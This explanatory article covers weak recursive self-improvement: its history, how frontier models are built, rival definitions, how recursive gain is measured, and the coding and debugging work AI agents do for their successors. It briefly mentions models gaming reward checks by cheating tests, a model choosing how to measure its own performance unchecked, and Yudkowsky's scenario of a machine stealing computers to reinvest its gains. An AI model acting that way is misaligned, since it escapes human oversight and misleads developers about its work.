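# Weak recursive self-improvement: how AI systems speed up the making of their successors while people direct the work

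## What is recursive self-improvement, and how is a frontier model made?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to make better AI systems, which then help to make better ones still. Authors disagree on how strong the effect must be, and how little people may contribute, for the process to count as RSI. In weak RSI, AI does much of the work on its successor (the next model that a developer trains), while people set the goals, make the tradeoffs and accept or reject the results. In strong RSI, an AI system would design, train and validate its successor without human direction. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, now practice roughly the weak form. The earliest descriptions of RSI were of the strong form, and they appeared decades before any of these developers existed.

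### Origins of the idea

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same again, and the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that later quotations often omit. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He also gave no reason why each round should bring as large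 a gain as the one before, although whether the process can sustain itself depends on this.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a chronology of the vocabulary, credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Cunningham dates Yudkowsky's chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, to its publication in 2007, but the manuscript is from 2002. The chapter describes a "seed AI", a program that understands and modifies its own code. When such a program improves one of its parts, that part becomes partly its own work. If its general ability later increases, it has a chance to improve the same part again. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that while the program is still weak, the human programmers probably account for nearly all the progress.

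He also separated "weakly" from "strongly" self-improving processes, by his own definitions. Human culture was his example of a weak one, because knowledge accumulates and makes further knowledge easier to get, but the brains that do the discovering stay the same. A strong one also improves whatever is doing the improving. Weak RSI in an AI company falls somewhere between the two, since each round changes the models that do part of the work but not the people. The AI researcher Eric Baum objected that he saw no real distinction, because language and the axiomatic method had changed human thinking itself. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, replied that people cannot, by thinking, speed up their neurons from 200 hertz to 200 megahertz or run their minds on a hundred times as much brain. Changes of that kind are at least possible for software. In one scenario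 in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), a machine rewrites its own programs, or buys or steals access to more computers, and so reinvests its gains without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

Programs that improve other programs are not new. An optimizing compiler rewrites code to run faster without changing the underlying method. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s, used rules of thumb that it could modify. Yudkowsky thought its results were significant, if perhaps a little exaggerated, and was puzzled that hardly anyone reused the design. Machine learning later introduced automated tuning, in which a program tries many settings for a training run and keeps those that score best on data held back for testing. Neural architecture search, which became popular around 2016, applies the same approach to the structure of a neural network. A search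 program proposes a layout, trains a network with it, and uses the network's score to choose the next proposal. Both techniques save researchers much work. A language model that writes code can also help with the next search, unlike the products of these earlier searches, such as a better photo classifier.

### From a program to a development process

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. To get a better one, a developer normally trains another model with new data and code, and usually more chips. No frontier model rewrites itself in the way Yudkowsky pictured. Instead, the company's whole development process improves from round to round, with one model helping to make the next.

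AI's part in the work has grown in steps. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that its staff wrote all their code and documents themselves until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents. An agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools, such as a text editor and the means to run programs. It acts, reads the result and picks its next action. Current agents can also pass hours of work on to other agents.

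Anthropic divides the work of making a frontier model into two broad categories. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. Both involve deciding what the model is for and what the company will give up to get it. The mix of work varies a lot from stage to stage.

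### The stages of making a model

Work on a frontier model begins with choosing **a research direction**. A company might aim for better coding or for a model that costs less to run, and it can rarely pursue everything at once. The choice is mainly about goals, but it also takes research judgement about which ideas are likely to work. There is little engineering at this stage.

**Small trial runs** come next, because a full-size run costs too much to use as a test. Researchers train small models of several sizes, with and without a proposed change, and extend the resulting curves to the size they plan to build. These curves, known as scaling laws, have been good predictors of the benefits of more computing power over a limited range, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind survey of how AI might develop past human level. The survey also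 notes cases where simple scaling laws break down, so a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Getting the code to run fast and correctly is engineering, while designing a fair comparison and interpreting the results is research.

Developers also have to divide their computing power, or compute, among three main uses, and a chip working on one is unavailable for the others. Training compute goes to training a model, especially the final run, and experimental compute goes to trial runs. Inference compute goes to running a model once it exists. Developers can often get better answers by using more inference compute on each question, so that the model produces a longer chain of intermediate text before it answers.

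**Data preparation** turns raw text into something fit to train on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers usually choose their sources, give more weight to high-quality ones such as Wikipedia and books, clean the text, and remove duplicates by web address and by document so that the model does not memorize repeated passages. Even SmolLM3, a small model by current standards, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in three stages, with a changing mixture of web pages, mathematics and code. Building the cleaning pipeline is engineering, while finding the best mixture is a research question that trial runs can at least partly answer. Trial runs cannot settle what material a company is willing to leave out for safety or ethical reasons.

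In **pretraining**, the model predicts each token in that text from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Keeping it going is mostly engineering, because hardware fails and errors in the code can spoil the result without stopping the run. When measurements drift from predictions based on the trial runs, people use research to decide how to respond. A larger model tends to be more capable but costs more each time somebody uses it.

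Pretraining is also where algorithmic efficiency counts most plainly. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so that a method which gets there with half the compute is twice as efficient. Genewein and colleagues put the long-run gain at about 3 times a year, and cite a newer estimate of about 6 times for modern models. They attribute most of it to many small changes that add up and only a little to breakthroughs. Chips deliver about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, and spending on them has grown about 2.5 times a year. Multiplied together,

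1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which Genewein and colleagues round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". They stress that every factor is uncertain, and the errors multiply too. Better software is the factor that AI agents can affect most directly, since more spending takes investors and more chips take factories.

Many developers now add a training stage before the next major one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it mid-training and reports that it typically uses 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected text, with a heavy share of science, mathematics and code. It is meant to teach the model habits that later training can strengthen, such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach.

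That later training is **reinforcement learning**. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

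Here r is the score of one attempt and A, the advantage, sets the direction and size of the adjustment. Suppose four of eight attempts are right and score 1, and the other four score 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so right answers get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them.

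A developer therefore needs a large supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model, each with a reliable way to score it. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on the open model of the same name, describes how its developers collected them. They gathered problems from open collections and competition archives in programming and science, and added artificial ones, including arithmetic on integers of 11 to 13 digits and simulated puzzle environments. They also built a pipeline to generate and validate extra test cases for the coding tasks. Fixed rules then removed problems without a unique final answer, and a second filter removed trivial and degenerate problems based on how accurately a model solved them. For agents, each problem is a whole working environment with files, tools and a program that checks the outcome.

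Most of this construction is engineering. The research is in finding out why training helps or fails, and the cause can be in a much earlier stage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes an experiment, OctoThinker, in which the same GRPO recipe produced strong reasoning gains in Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, but failed entirely on Meta's Llama. The difference came from mid-training. Qwen already showed some self-correction, which reinforcement learning could build on. Choosing what the scoring program should reward is a decision about goals, and it is easy to get wrong. If the program checks only that the code passes its tests, training will also favour code that passes by cheating.

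In **evaluation**, developers test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring. Running thousands of tasks reliably takes engineering work. Researchers have to determine whether a score reflects ability or test questions that slipped into the training data. To avoid such leaks, the developers of Step 3.5 Flash left out all competition problems from 2024 to 2026. Managers decide which results count when a new version is better at one thing and worse at another.

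The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, is one of two measures that recur in the debate over the pace of progress. It combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Its statistical method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, which puts models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. The points have no natural unit, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

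A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The research organization METR usually reports it at a 50% success rate. Anthropic cites a horizon of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. At that success rate, a model with a 12-hour horizon fails about half of 12-hour tasks, so its work still needs to be checked.

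In **safety testing**, staff and outside testers try to get harmful help from the model, for instance with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and look for signs that it deceives its users or works around restrictions. The engineering work is building test environments and safeguards, such as filters on requests. The research problem is harder than in ordinary evaluation, because testers who find no dangerous behaviour may have missed it. People must also decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, since test results alone can't settle that.

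The last step is **the decision to release**. A company can offer the model to everyone, restrict it to selected customers, send it back for more training or shelve it, and it weighs the risks against revenue and the position of its competitors. Engineers prepare the model to serve users at an affordable cost, and little research remains. A model can start work on its successor before release. Anthropic's chart of code output per employee has two entries for Claude Mythos Preview, one for access inside the company and one for its release.

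## What counts as weak recursive self-improvement?

"Weak RSI" is a descriptive label for a practice that has no settled name in the field. Researchers, company staff and journalists mostly write "recursive self-improvement" without an adjective, and they mean different things by it. By some definitions every frontier developer already practices RSI, and by others nobody does, so a good part of the disagreement is about the word. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an analysis from the research institute RAND, give two facts that both camps could probably accept. Several frontier companies report that AI generates most of their new code, but no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

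### Rival definitions

Two researchers at METR sorted definitions of RSI into three families in an informal note about their work on its economics. All three involve feedback, in which more capable models help improve models further. The broadest family includes any such feedback, and the note lists Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who use the term this way. A narrower definition, which the note attributes to Lambert, requires feedback strong enough to produce super-exponential growth. Growth of 5% every month is exponential, and it becomes super-exponential if the percentage keeps rising. The last family requires full autonomy, with AI systems doing the whole job themselves.

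Lambert's definition is about how strong the feedback is and the autonomy definition is about who does the work, so neither implies the other. Progress at a fully automated company could slow down because each improvement is harder than the last, while progress at a company full of human researchers could speed up.

The note takes its example of the autonomy definition from *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve the term for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". They add that the field has not reached that point yet. Cunningham records that Clark used two versions of the idea in his newsletter the same month, June 2026. The "maximalist" version is also a system that designs its own successor, while the "prosaic" version is a compounding speedup in AI companies' productivity. Prosaic RSI is close to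 weak RSI but requires more, because a speedup compounds only if each round makes the next one faster.

Academic authors are split in much the same way. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, starts from an AI system that designs and creates a better one, and says companies are only starting to pursue this. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey of self-improving agents, sets a much lower bar. A system has to take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised version in later work and later improvement. Genewein and colleagues also define RSI broadly, as AI facilitating its own research and development. They explain that "self" means only that the process feeds back into itself, and implies nothing about whether the machine has a self. In their account, recursive improvement can come through changes to a system's own code,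 through data, or through many agents that divide the work and specialize.

The LessWrong post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes "easy" from "hard" recursive self-improvement (RSI). In easy RSI, AI gets so good at research that it replaces human AI developers and trains a better model from scratch, as if GPT-5 trained GPT-6. In hard RSI, a model changes its own architecture while keeping exactly the same memories and goals, as if GPT-5 made itself more efficient. The post suggests hard RSI may be impossible with neural networks. Even easy RSI goes well beyond weak RSI, because it no longer involves human researchers.

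One commenter replied that the cases form a continuum. Some people already see partial RSI in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because it writes most of the code for its own improvements. The commenter asked how far removed from the process people would have to be for that to count as full RSI.

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 preprint by 35 researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and other Chinese institutions, divides this continuum into five levels. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarizes them. At Level 1, people design each upgrade and the AI only carries it out. At Level 2, the AI finds its own weaknesses and picks the remedy. At Levels 3 and 4, it also chooses what to learn and how to adjust once it is in use. At Level 5, it can rework the process by which it improves. According to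 CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an improvement also has to outlast a single task and pass to successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects one of its answers doesn't qualify for any level.

The preprint sorts 491 existing papers into these levels, with 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9% at Level 5. The classification is the preprint's own, and the preprint had not been peer reviewed when Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* covered it at the end of October. The figures show what kind of change each paper attempts, not how well the change worked. Sustained gains across several generations of models remain an open problem even for research at the top level.

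Sarma and Steratore's team at RAND also offers a taxonomy, which categorizes "RSI-relevant activity". That term can include work that contributes to RSI without amounting to it. Ajeya Cotra's automation milestones, which track what would happen to a sector's output if people or AI systems left it, are more useful for identifying where weak RSI becomes strong.

### A working test

None of these schemes quite isolates the arrangement that AI companies now use. A working test for weak RSI has three conditions:

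1. Work done by an AI system enters its successor, for example as code, training data or experimental results that the developer keeps.
2. The successor is better than its predecessor at that same kind of work.
3. People still set the goals, make the tradeoffs and decide which results to accept.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, from a personal newsletter, kenhuangus similarly describes a system that helps build a successor that is better at the same kind of work, and allows that the loop may be "weak, partial, and heavily supervised".

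AI contribution is the easiest of these conditions to document, since developers keep records of who or what wrote each change. A strict check would also cover whether the contribution made a difference. In *From Grind to Grasp*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, Sunehag (2026) asks whether varying some part of the old system changes how the new one comes about. An agent could write thousands of lines of the successor's training code and still make little difference if engineers would have written equivalent lines in the same week.

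RSI is weak rather than strong when people direct it. They don't have to do most of the work or even read all of it, but they must choose the aims and be able to refuse the result. A process at Level 5 of the Chinese framework could therefore still be weak RSI. The Rundown AI reports that even at that level, the framework allows people to set objectives, protect the evaluations, grant access to resources and veto releases.

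The remaining condition, and the hardest to establish, is recursive gain, which means that the successor has to be better at making the next improvement. If it isn't, the developer is using AI to build AI, but the improvement doesn't feed back into further development.

### Why recursive gain is hard to prove

A more capable model isn't necessarily better at building models. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers gave the assumption that links the two a name, the "proportionality thesis", which holds, as Cunningham quotes it, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good's original argument depends on something like this to get from one round of improvement to the next. Whether the thesis holds for current models is an empirical question, and the answer could vary with the kind of work. A model might improve a great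 deal at medical questions and law exams without getting any better at finding a fault in a training run.

Sunehag turns recursive gain into a comparison of work. Let q be the size of an improvement, measured from the system that makes it. One way for a round to show positive recursive gain is

work(successor, q) < work(predecessor, q),

so that the successor needs less work than its predecessor did for a comparable step. The other is a larger step with the same resources. Sunehag speaks of recursive self-improvement only when such gains continue along a chain of systems, each of which helps to produce the next.

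Suppose model A scores 50 on a test. A team works 1,000 hours with A's help to produce model B, which scores 55, and then 1,200 hours with B's help to produce model C, which scores 60. By Sunehag's criterion, the second round has no positive recursive gain, because a comparable five-point step needed more work. But the later points may be harder to get. If the same team, starting from the same place with only A's help, would have needed 1,500 hours to go from 55 to 60, then B is the better assistant.

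A process passes the working test for weak RSI if B beats A from the same starting point. Sunehag's criterion also requires the feedback to be strong enough for B's advantage to outweigh the rising difficulty, so a process can pass the working test and fail his.

It also matters whose work one counts. Sunehag keeps human effort and machine computation separate, because AI can reduce one while increasing the other. If a project needs h units of human work and m units of machine work, and people and machines can do at most θₕ and θₘ units a day, then

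time ≥ max(h / θₕ, m / θₘ).

Suppose a project needs 1,000 hours of human work, done at 100 hours a day, and enough computation to keep the company's chips busy for four days. It takes at least ten days, even if the two run at the same time. If a better agent halves the human work but doubles the computation, the human part takes five days and the machine part eight, so the minimum is now eight days. The project can finish sooner despite using twice as much computation, and cutting the human work further would save no more time. A company that reports faster development has therefore not shown recursive gain in the sense of less total work.

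Progress can accelerate without any recursive gain. Sunehag's examples are new ways to store and share knowledge, more people working in parallel, and a growing supply of code and training tasks from outside the company. These can shorten the time between models even when each comparable advance takes more total work than the last.

Researchers rarely isolate recursive gain, even when they claim it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, read 114 studies in full, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. They separate "product claims", about how good the final system is, from "process claims", about how the improvement procedure behaves. Of the 90 studies, 90% tested the final system, at least loosely, on something beyond the tasks used in development, and 60% used tasks that had played no part in choosing between versions. Only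 22% checked the results of two or more reruns of the whole process, so many of the other results could come from one lucky run.

Twenty-six of the studies claimed that the improvement procedure itself had become better. Of these, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four ran what Chen and colleagues call a swap test, which gives the old and new procedures the same system to work on and the same resources, then tests what each produces. If the new procedure gets a later, better system to work on, or more computing power, nobody can tell how much of the result is due to the procedure.

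A rising score can also mislead because the signal used to decide which changes to keep can drift away from what the developer wants. In one study that Chen and colleagues describe, a model judged its own outputs and accepted more and more of them, while its accuracy on hidden answers stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes to the robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the target task.

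The census covers research papers, mostly about systems smaller than frontier models, so we can't learn from it what companies have measured internally. But a full swap test on a frontier model would be extremely expensive. The developer would have to train two successors, one with the old model's help and one with the new model's, starting from the same code and data and using the same number of chips. Smaller tests are more realistic, such as giving both models the same failed training runs to repair. These would establish a gain on that task, but people would still have to judge how much the task matters to the whole work of making a successor.

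### Autonomy and pass-through

The strength of the feedback can vary independently of the amount of human involvement, though definitions based on autonomy can lead readers to assume that less involvement means stronger feedback. Autonomy is how much of a piece of work AI does without human direction or correction. Pass-through is how much of an AI-made improvement survives testing and integration and reaches the successor.

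Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calls pass-through "operational closure" and gives it a place in a mathematical model:

realized gain = χ × a.

Here a is the gain that better AI could bring to later research if none of it were lost during development, and χ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction that is preserved. Suppose a closely supervised team uses agents whose work could raise research productivity by 10%, and careful review and quick integration preserve 80% of this. The realized gain is 8%. A second team lets its agents run for weeks without supervision. Their work could raise productivity by 20%, but most of it fails evaluation or is never integrated into the main training code, so only 30% of the gain is preserved. The second team's realized gain is 6%, which is smaller than the first team's even though its agents have more autonomy.

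Burtsev writes that pass-through can be low in an autonomous process because the outputs may fail their tests, the company may be unable to run them safely, or they may never spread into the successor. Supervision need not lower pass-through if people can evaluate and integrate the work efficiently. But pass-through can change with volume. A team that can easily review fifty agent-written changes a day may fall behind at five thousand, making human review the bottleneck. Removing the reviewers would clear the queue but might let in faults that spoil later work, so it would not necessarily raise the useful part of what gets through.

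*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which covers robots and other machines that act in the physical world, also separates the degree of human involvement from the strength of the evidence. Its four evidence levels are an adjustment within a single task (L0), a lasting gain in later attempts (L1), inherited changes to the improvement process (L2), and a verified advantage for the revised improver (L3). A heavily supervised system could therefore reach L3, while a fully autonomous one could stay at L0.

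Outsiders have some information about autonomy at AI companies and very little about pass-through. The share of code written by AI, which companies often publish, measures neither, because people may have directed and corrected every line and the code may have added nothing to the successor. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting anywhere in the industry, from frontier labs to the leading hardware vendors, on how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas generated by AI, or on how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs.

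### Four borderline cases

**A compiler that compiles itself.** Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so an old version turns the new version's source code into a working program. If the new version optimizes better, it can become faster by compiling its own source again, but repeating this step produces the same program. No AI takes part, and the programmers supply each new idea, so this is not weak RSI even though the compiler is applied to itself.

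**A model trained on its predecessor's outputs** clearly incorporates the predecessor's work, and people usually choose which outputs to keep. To count as weak recursive self-improvement, the successor must also produce better training material than its predecessor did, which good benchmark scores don't establish. Chen and colleagues cite research in which repeated training on generated data instead narrowed the range of outputs or made performance worse.

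**An agent rewriting its own tools but not its weights** counts as weak RSI only if the better tools then help build the next model, and a swap test finds that they do so better than the old ones. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that researchers on software agents now use "recursive self-improvement" for such systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that edits its own code, is a well-known example. The evidence is mixed. *Dalek* (2026) cites an experiment in which automatically evolved tools and control code did not consistently beat giving the agent more computation at the same budget.

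**A model that debugs its successor's training run** is the clearest candidate. Zero Shot Press' *The Recursive Loop* reports that OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as having done similar work on its own training. If engineers keep the fix and still decide what the run is for, the only thing left to show is recursive gain, which would require the successor to find such faults more often or with less effort than its predecessor on comparable runs.

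In the tool-rewriting case, the result also depends heavily on the ability of the underlying model. *Dalek* describes an earlier system called STOP, in which a program for improving other programs received its own code as input while the language model behind it stayed the same. Average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models.

### Is the weak sense too broad?

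Critics object that a definition that leaves people in charge fits almost any technology. Engineers use computers to design the chips for faster computers, and toolmakers use precise lathes to make more precise lathes. In both cases the product helps to make its successor, the successor is better at the same work, and people set the goals. Both would pass the working test if "AI" were replaced with "machine", although neither led to an intelligence explosion. *When Intelligence Learns to Invent Itself*, a trade-press article, complains that almost anything involving repetition is now called "recursive", even a chatbot that tries again after a poor answer. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* records the same division among observers of AI research. Some see the use of AI tools as the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as something more mundane.

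A related complaint is that the label overstates what the companies have achieved. Der Spiegel (2026) quotes a researcher named Yang who denies that present practice is genuine RSI. His reasons are that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and that AI is not good enough at evaluating its own results, so developers have to check its code line by line. He and those who say that RSI has begun may largely agree on the facts, but he uses the autonomy definition and they use the broad one. Under the working test, his first reason describes human direction, which weak RSI includes by definition. His second is relevant to pass-through, because time spent checking and discarding code reduces what reaches the successor.

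The objection is right that passing the test predicts very little. Technologies commonly contribute to their own improvement, and the effort needed for each advance often grows faster than the help they provide. Sunehag cites economic research that found rising research effort and falling research productivity across a range of industries, most of which had better tools every decade. AI could turn out the same way. Unlike a lathe, however, a single AI model can write code, prepare data, run experiments and interpret the results, so it can help with many stages of its successor's development at once. This is a reason to expect stronger feedback than usual, though bottlenecks elsewhere could cancel the advantage.

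The amount of feedback matters more than whether it exists. This is why the two METR researchers avoid "RSI" as a technical term and ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even after human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. Researchers can't tell this from the speed of progress alone. Burtsev points out that more computing power or more researchers can produce rapid progress even when feedback is weak, while a self-amplifying process may start too slowly for anyone to notice. Researchers therefore have to estimate each link in the loop separately. The METR researchers are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

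## Which engineering tasks do AI systems do in building their successors?

Engineering is the best-documented part of the loop because companies can count things like lines of code, crashed jobs and hours of chip time. Nearly all of these counts come from the companies themselves. Some of the work, such as speeding up training code, affects the next model directly, while other work, such as improving an internal dashboard, may not affect it at all.

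### Writing code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before the company released a research preview of Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Merging a change means adding it to the shared code that everyone builds on, so discarded drafts don't count.

To calculate Claude's share of its code, Anthropic uses software to try to trace every line merged to production to its author, then divides Claude's lines by all merged lines. The company considers the result conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's work and the other lines include files generated by ordinary programs. People therefore typed less than the 20% of lines not credited to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. A script for a single experiment can matter a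 great deal to research even if nobody merges it.

Google has announced a similar rise in the share of its new code that AI generates, from 25% to 50% and then to 75%. Most of Google's programmers work on products such as Search, Maps and Android, so even an exact company-wide share would be little evidence of how Google builds its Gemini models. Anthropic's figure has the same problem to a lesser degree, since it combines code that trains Claude with code that runs the app.

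Other percentages sound similar but measure something else. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* also quotes the president, Greg Brockman, as saying that in December 2025 models went from being able to do about 20% of typical engineering tasks to about 80%. That is the share of tasks models could do, which may differ from the share of lines they wrote. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the average engineer generates 99% of their output tokens with Codex, the company's coding agent. This figure compares Codex with ChatGPT, so it shows which OpenAI product engineers prefer and excludes whatever they type by hand.

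Even a perfect count of the lines a model wrote would not show who designed the code. Brockman described an engineer who now gives the model a design document and watches it write the system, add measurements and tune its performance. Every line counts as the model's, although the engineer made many of the important decisions in the document. Anthropic's engineers sometimes give Claude a vague problem and let it choose the method, but a line count doesn't distinguish that code from code written to an engineer's design.

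The share is no better as a measure of time saved. Suppose an engineer spends a quarter of the week typing code and the rest on design, debugging, review and meetings. If AI takes over all the typing and does it instantly, the same work takes 75% as long, and output rises by

1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.33 times.

The AI share of the code has risen from 0 to 100%, but the engineer produces only a third more. The gain would be smaller if reviewing the code took extra time, and larger if the agent also did the debugging. People also ask for more code when it takes less effort to produce. Anthropic's staff use Claude for exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup that they would otherwise have skipped. This work raises Claude's share of the code without saving time, so researchers studying productivity have to measure time directly.

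The share of technical advances that AI produces would be a more useful number for understanding the feedback loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the biggest unknowns that companies could help to resolve by publishing data.

Anthropic has some evidence on whether the code works. Another Claude model judges coding sessions and counts a session as a success if the agent clearly completed the task without needing correction. The success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The company warns that changes in what people ask for can move the rate in the short term, and a Claude judge may share the blind spots of the Claude it is judging. Many employees think Claude's code was less readable than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as readable by mid-2026, though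 not everyone agrees.

### Keeping a training run going

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) gives one of the most specific accounts of a model helping with its own training. It calls the coding model "instrumental in creating itself". Staff used early versions to improve the training and support the deployment of later ones, so part of the feedback took place before the model was finished.

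OpenAI's research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run. Codex also tracked patterns during training, analysed the quality of the model's interactions, proposed fixes, and built applications that showed researchers how the new model's behaviour differed from that of earlier ones. Of the uses OpenAI describes, these uses by the research team are the most likely to have affected the model's weights. OpenAI doesn't report how many faults Codex found or how many of its fixes the team adopted.

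Much of the other work was on the software around the model. The engineering team used Codex to adapt the harness, the program that assembles the model's input and runs its tools. When users ran into odd behaviour, Codex helped find bugs in how the harness presented context and explain why the system rarely reused stored results from earlier computation. During the launch, the model adjusted the number of chips serving users as traffic rose and fell. This work made the product better or cheaper to run but did not change the model's weights.

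Codex also helped with evaluation. One researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model got done in each turn of a conversation. The model wrote several simple text-matching rules to estimate how often it asked for clarification, how often users reacted well or badly, and how far the task had advanced. It ran these over all the session logs and reported more progress per turn and fewer clarifying questions. The researcher chose the question but let the model decide how to measure the answer, which is risky when the model is measuring itself. OpenAI mentions no separate check of the rules.

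*With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code*, a press report, called it an overstatement to say, as some headlines about the announcement did, that "Codex built itself". It pointed out that other software companies already use AI for deployment, debugging and test results. These tasks are ordinary, but at OpenAI some of them contributed to a new model. OpenAI's account therefore supports two conditions of weak RSI, that AI work enters the successor and that people direct it, but it contains no test of recursive gain.

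Anthropic describes a case with a clearer result. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text, access to the cluster and little else. Claude worked through the running jobs, changing one environment setting at a time, until it found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally take two to three days. It is easy to check whether a job still crashes, but the company chose the example, so we can't infer from it how often such attempts fail.

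OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) provides broader, though indirect, evidence. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions moved. These measures are crude but harder to inflate than lines of code. The agents still need a good deal of steering. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

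### Making training and serving faster

Optimization suits AI agents because a program can check that new code gives the right answer and time how long it takes. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025) and that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in a white paper (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

A person describes the problem and supplies a working program, usually a naive one, and an evaluator that scores any replacement. AlphaEvolve then puts earlier programs from a database into prompts for Gemini models, which propose changes. A fast model proposes many changes, and a stronger one proposes fewer but better ones. The system compiles and scores the results, adds the best correct programs to the database, and repeats the process. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that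 the selection also preserves some variety, for example in length and complexity, because a search that kept only the best program so far could get stuck.

Gemini's weights stay fixed during AlphaEvolve's search. Improvements accumulate in the database of programs, and people decide whether to use the best one. They can also do substantial work at the start. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

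AlphaEvolve contributed most directly to a successor by speeding up a kernel, a small program that carries out one heavily used operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices, which makes up much of a neural network's work. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the multiplication into smaller pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. According to *Google’s AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math*, a summary of the white paper, the 23% is an average improvement over rules that experts had designed.

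The two numbers differ so much because the kernel accounts for only a small part of training. If a fraction f of the total time goes to an operation, and that operation becomes s times as fast, then

share of total time saved = f × (1 − 1/s).

With s = 1.23, the bracket is about 0.19, so f is about 5% if the total saving is 1%. Novikov told VentureBeat that the kernel's running time improved by 23%. If he meant that the time fell by 23%, f is a little over 4%. Either way, eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would have shortened training by only about 5%.

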